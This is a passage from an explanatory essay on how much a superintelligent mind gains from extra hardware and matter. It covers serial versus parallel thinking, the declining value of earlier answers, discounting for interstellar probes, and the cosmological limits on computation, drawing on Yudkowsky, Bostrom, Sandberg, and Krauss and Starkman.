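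The gains also don't extend to every hard problem. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), they cover Independent Set, the search for the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. But no gain is known for several problems whose solutions must form one connected piece, because expressing that requirement as 3-SAT takes around n log n variables, which more than cancels the saving. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow adds that the travelling salesman problem still takes about 2^n steps in the worst case. A billion times more hardware therefore guarantees an exact answer for only 30 more cities. Programs have solved the problem for 85,900 cities because those cases were far easier than the worst.

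So with known algorithms, adding hardware still brings close to logarithmic returns on the hardest cases of 3-SAT, but the main reason for thinking that no algorithm could do better is gone. Anthropic's model found its method while writing 14 million tokens, a tiny computation compared with those of a planet-sized machine. That is some evidence that a mind facing a hard problem should spend part of its effort looking for a better algorithm before adding another planet's worth of hardware.

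### More thinkers or faster ones

Extra matter can't speed up steps that must happen in order, and Yudkowsky argues that much of human progress consisted of such steps. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. In Yudkowsky's view, the obvious difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is that discoveries had time to build on one another.

His example from industry is the chip maker Intel, which could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, but didn't. This suggests that Intel expected its best future ideas to depend on ideas it didn't yet have. But the example is weaker than it looks, because Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere, as Carl Shulman suggested in comments on a draft.

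The contrast between brains and computers is clearer. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, however many neurons take part. A 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day. A conversation with one remark every five seconds, continued without a break for 150,000 years, would be only about 10¹² remarks long.

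Suppose a research programme needs a hundred discoveries, made one after another. Each takes 1,000 days of testing ideas, which copies of a mind can divide among themselves, followed by one day of thought, which they can't divide. A single copy needs 274 years. A thousand copies need 200 days and a million need just over 100, but a billion would finish less than three hours sooner than a million. Processors ten times as fast would cut the million copies' time to about ten days. For this kind of work, a mind with plenty of hardware should make that hardware faster and more compact before adding more.

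Serial speed also has diminishing returns. Yudkowsky discusses the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and machinery. If the day of work that can't be divided is an experiment rather than thought, faster processors won't shorten it. More matter might help, because the mind could build more laboratories and pursue several branches of the research at once, though most of those branches would turn out to be unnecessary.

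Yudkowsky also describes, without endorsing it, a position in which w units of thinking improve a mind's performance only in proportion to log w. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve only logarithmically more than one, and might not be worth building. Adding people to a scientific field probably brings better than logarithmic returns when they work on separate problems, but perhaps not when they are all searching for the same next step.

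### What an earlier answer is worth

Extra hardware often just lets the mind reach an answer sooner. Sandberg follows Bostrom in counting the value of a discovery as the value of having the solution earlier, not the whole value of the solution. Returns then fall steeply even for work that can be split perfectly across the hardware.

A computation might keep one unit of hardware busy for 1,000 years and produce an answer worth the same amount in every year that the mind has it. Ten units would finish it in 100 years, which gains 900 years of use. A hundred units would finish it in ten years and gain another 90, and a thousand units would gain only nine more. In general, p units take 1,000/p years, so the marginal return falls as 1/p², even though throughput rises in proportion to the hardware.

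Deadlines change the pattern, because an answer that arrives late may be worth nothing. Sandberg's examples include the Japanese earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shock wave reaches them, and car airbags, whose controllers have to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Speeding up a computer that is slightly too slow to meet its deadline is worth a great deal. Once it meets the deadline, more speed mainly allows a more sophisticated decision. Airbag electronics were fast enough by the early 1970s.

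If computers improve quickly enough, a machine that starts a job later may finish it sooner. Suppose a job would take a hundred years on today's hardware, the speed of new hardware doubles every two years, and the owner can't move the job once it has started. The owner would finish soonest by waiting about ten years and then running the job in about three. This is a reason against acquiring matter early just to run long computations. It no longer applies once technology has matured, and it never applied to securing matter before a rival does.

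### Whether discounting cancels out

A result from a distant star may also arrive too late to be worth much to an agent that discounts the future. Bostrom replies in a footnote that, "modulo a constant factor", discounting reduces the value of the resources used for a later probe as well as the value of what it finds.

That constant factor can be very large. Suppose a probe launched in year t costs K, and its results, worth G, reach home L years later. At a discount rate of δ a year, the present cost is K/(1 + δ)^t and the present gain is G/(1 + δ)^(t+L). The launch date cancels out, as Bostrom says, but the lag doesn't. The launch is worthwhile only if

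G/K > (1 + δ)^L.

At 0.1 per cent a year, the gain has to exceed the cost by these factors.

| Distance | Results travel home at light speed | Probe also travels out at nearly light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 light-years | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 light-years | 22,000 | 480 million |

The probe uses up home resources at launch, so the travel time discounts the gain but not the resources spent. Sandberg cites an economic principle with the same effect, Paul Krugman's "first fundamental theorem of interstellar trade". It holds that goods or information in transit bear the same interest rate as those at home, so a result that takes 1,000 years to arrive has to earn 1,000 years of interest.

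The answer is different if a colony supplies the resources. A colony 10,000 light-years away could spend them on computing for home, but the results would take 10,000 years to arrive. If it builds a probe instead, home misses those results and later receives the probe's, and most of the delay cancels because both effects reach home late. For a star ten light-years farther out, a probe at half the speed of light takes 20 years to arrive and its results travel for an extra ten years, so the gain has to exceed the loss by only 3 per cent. Bostrom's footnote is therefore largely right about probes that copy themselves along the way, since home supplies the resources only for the first.

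The first launch still has to be worth the resources it uses. If matter were spread evenly through space, and probes and results travelled at nearly light speed, an endless expansion would be worth only as much to this agent as immediate use of everything within about 900 light-years. That region has so many stars that launching one probe would be worthwhile under almost any plausible estimate of the resources needed, although nearly all the value would come from the nearest 10,000 light-years.

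Much depends on the discount rate. A patient mind might still discount by 0.1 per cent a year if it had that chance of being destroyed each year. At 0.001 per cent, a round trip to a site 10,000 light-years away reduces the gain by only 18 per cent. If the agent values what happens at the destination, such as the lives of new minds there, the discount applies only to the outward trip.

### The cosmic limit

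For an agent that doesn't discount at all, the expansion of the universe sets the final limit. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, assume that constant dark energy keeps accelerating the expansion. Anything more than about 14 billion light-years away is already out of reach. Machines that leave now at nearly light speed and must send something back can use matter only out to half that distance.

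Krauss and Starkman imagine self-copying machines that turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The radiation loses energy on the way because the expansion of the universe stretches it. Computing where the matter is avoids this loss, but each outpost has only a limited time before its answers can no longer reach home. The table applies Krauss and Starkman's formulas.

| Present distance | Share of beamed energy that reaches home | Time to compute on the spot |
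|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion light-years | 89% | 31 billion years |
| 3.5 billion light-years | 67% | 15 billion years |
| 5.6 billion light-years | 33% | 6 billion years |
| 7 billion light-years | none | none |

One estimate puts the total energy a civilisation could ever collect and bring home at 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The calculation seems to count the thinning-out of matter twice, and correcting this would roughly triple the figure. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, below which a computer can't cool without using energy. At that temperature, 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules is enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Starting from one bit and doubling every 18 months, a civilisation would reach this number in 600 years. Reversible computing might stretch the energy over more steps, but correcting errors would still use energy.

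Krauss and Starkman find that, with constant dark energy, computing at the outposts that collect energy yields only about a sixth as much computation as beaming the energy home, because a central computer can store the energy and work for any length of time. The comparison reverses if dark energy grows stronger over time. The minimum temperature then rises, so processing a bit takes more energy the later it happens, and the outposts gain by working early. In one such case, they do up to 10¹⁰ times as much computation as the central computer.

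Computing on the spot should also be better whenever the owner wants results soon. An outpost 3.5 billion light-years away can use all of its energy at once, while only two thirds of it would reach home. But such an owner would have little interest in an outpost that far away, because at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a result that arrives after seven billion years has almost no value.

Even the patient agent would gain little foresight from all the energy it could ever collect. If it can check one sequence of actions per bit, with ten options per step, that energy would let it look 120 steps ahead. A computer made from a kilogram of ordinary matter could look 40 steps ahead in one second, at Lloyd's estimate of 10⁴⁰ operations per second.
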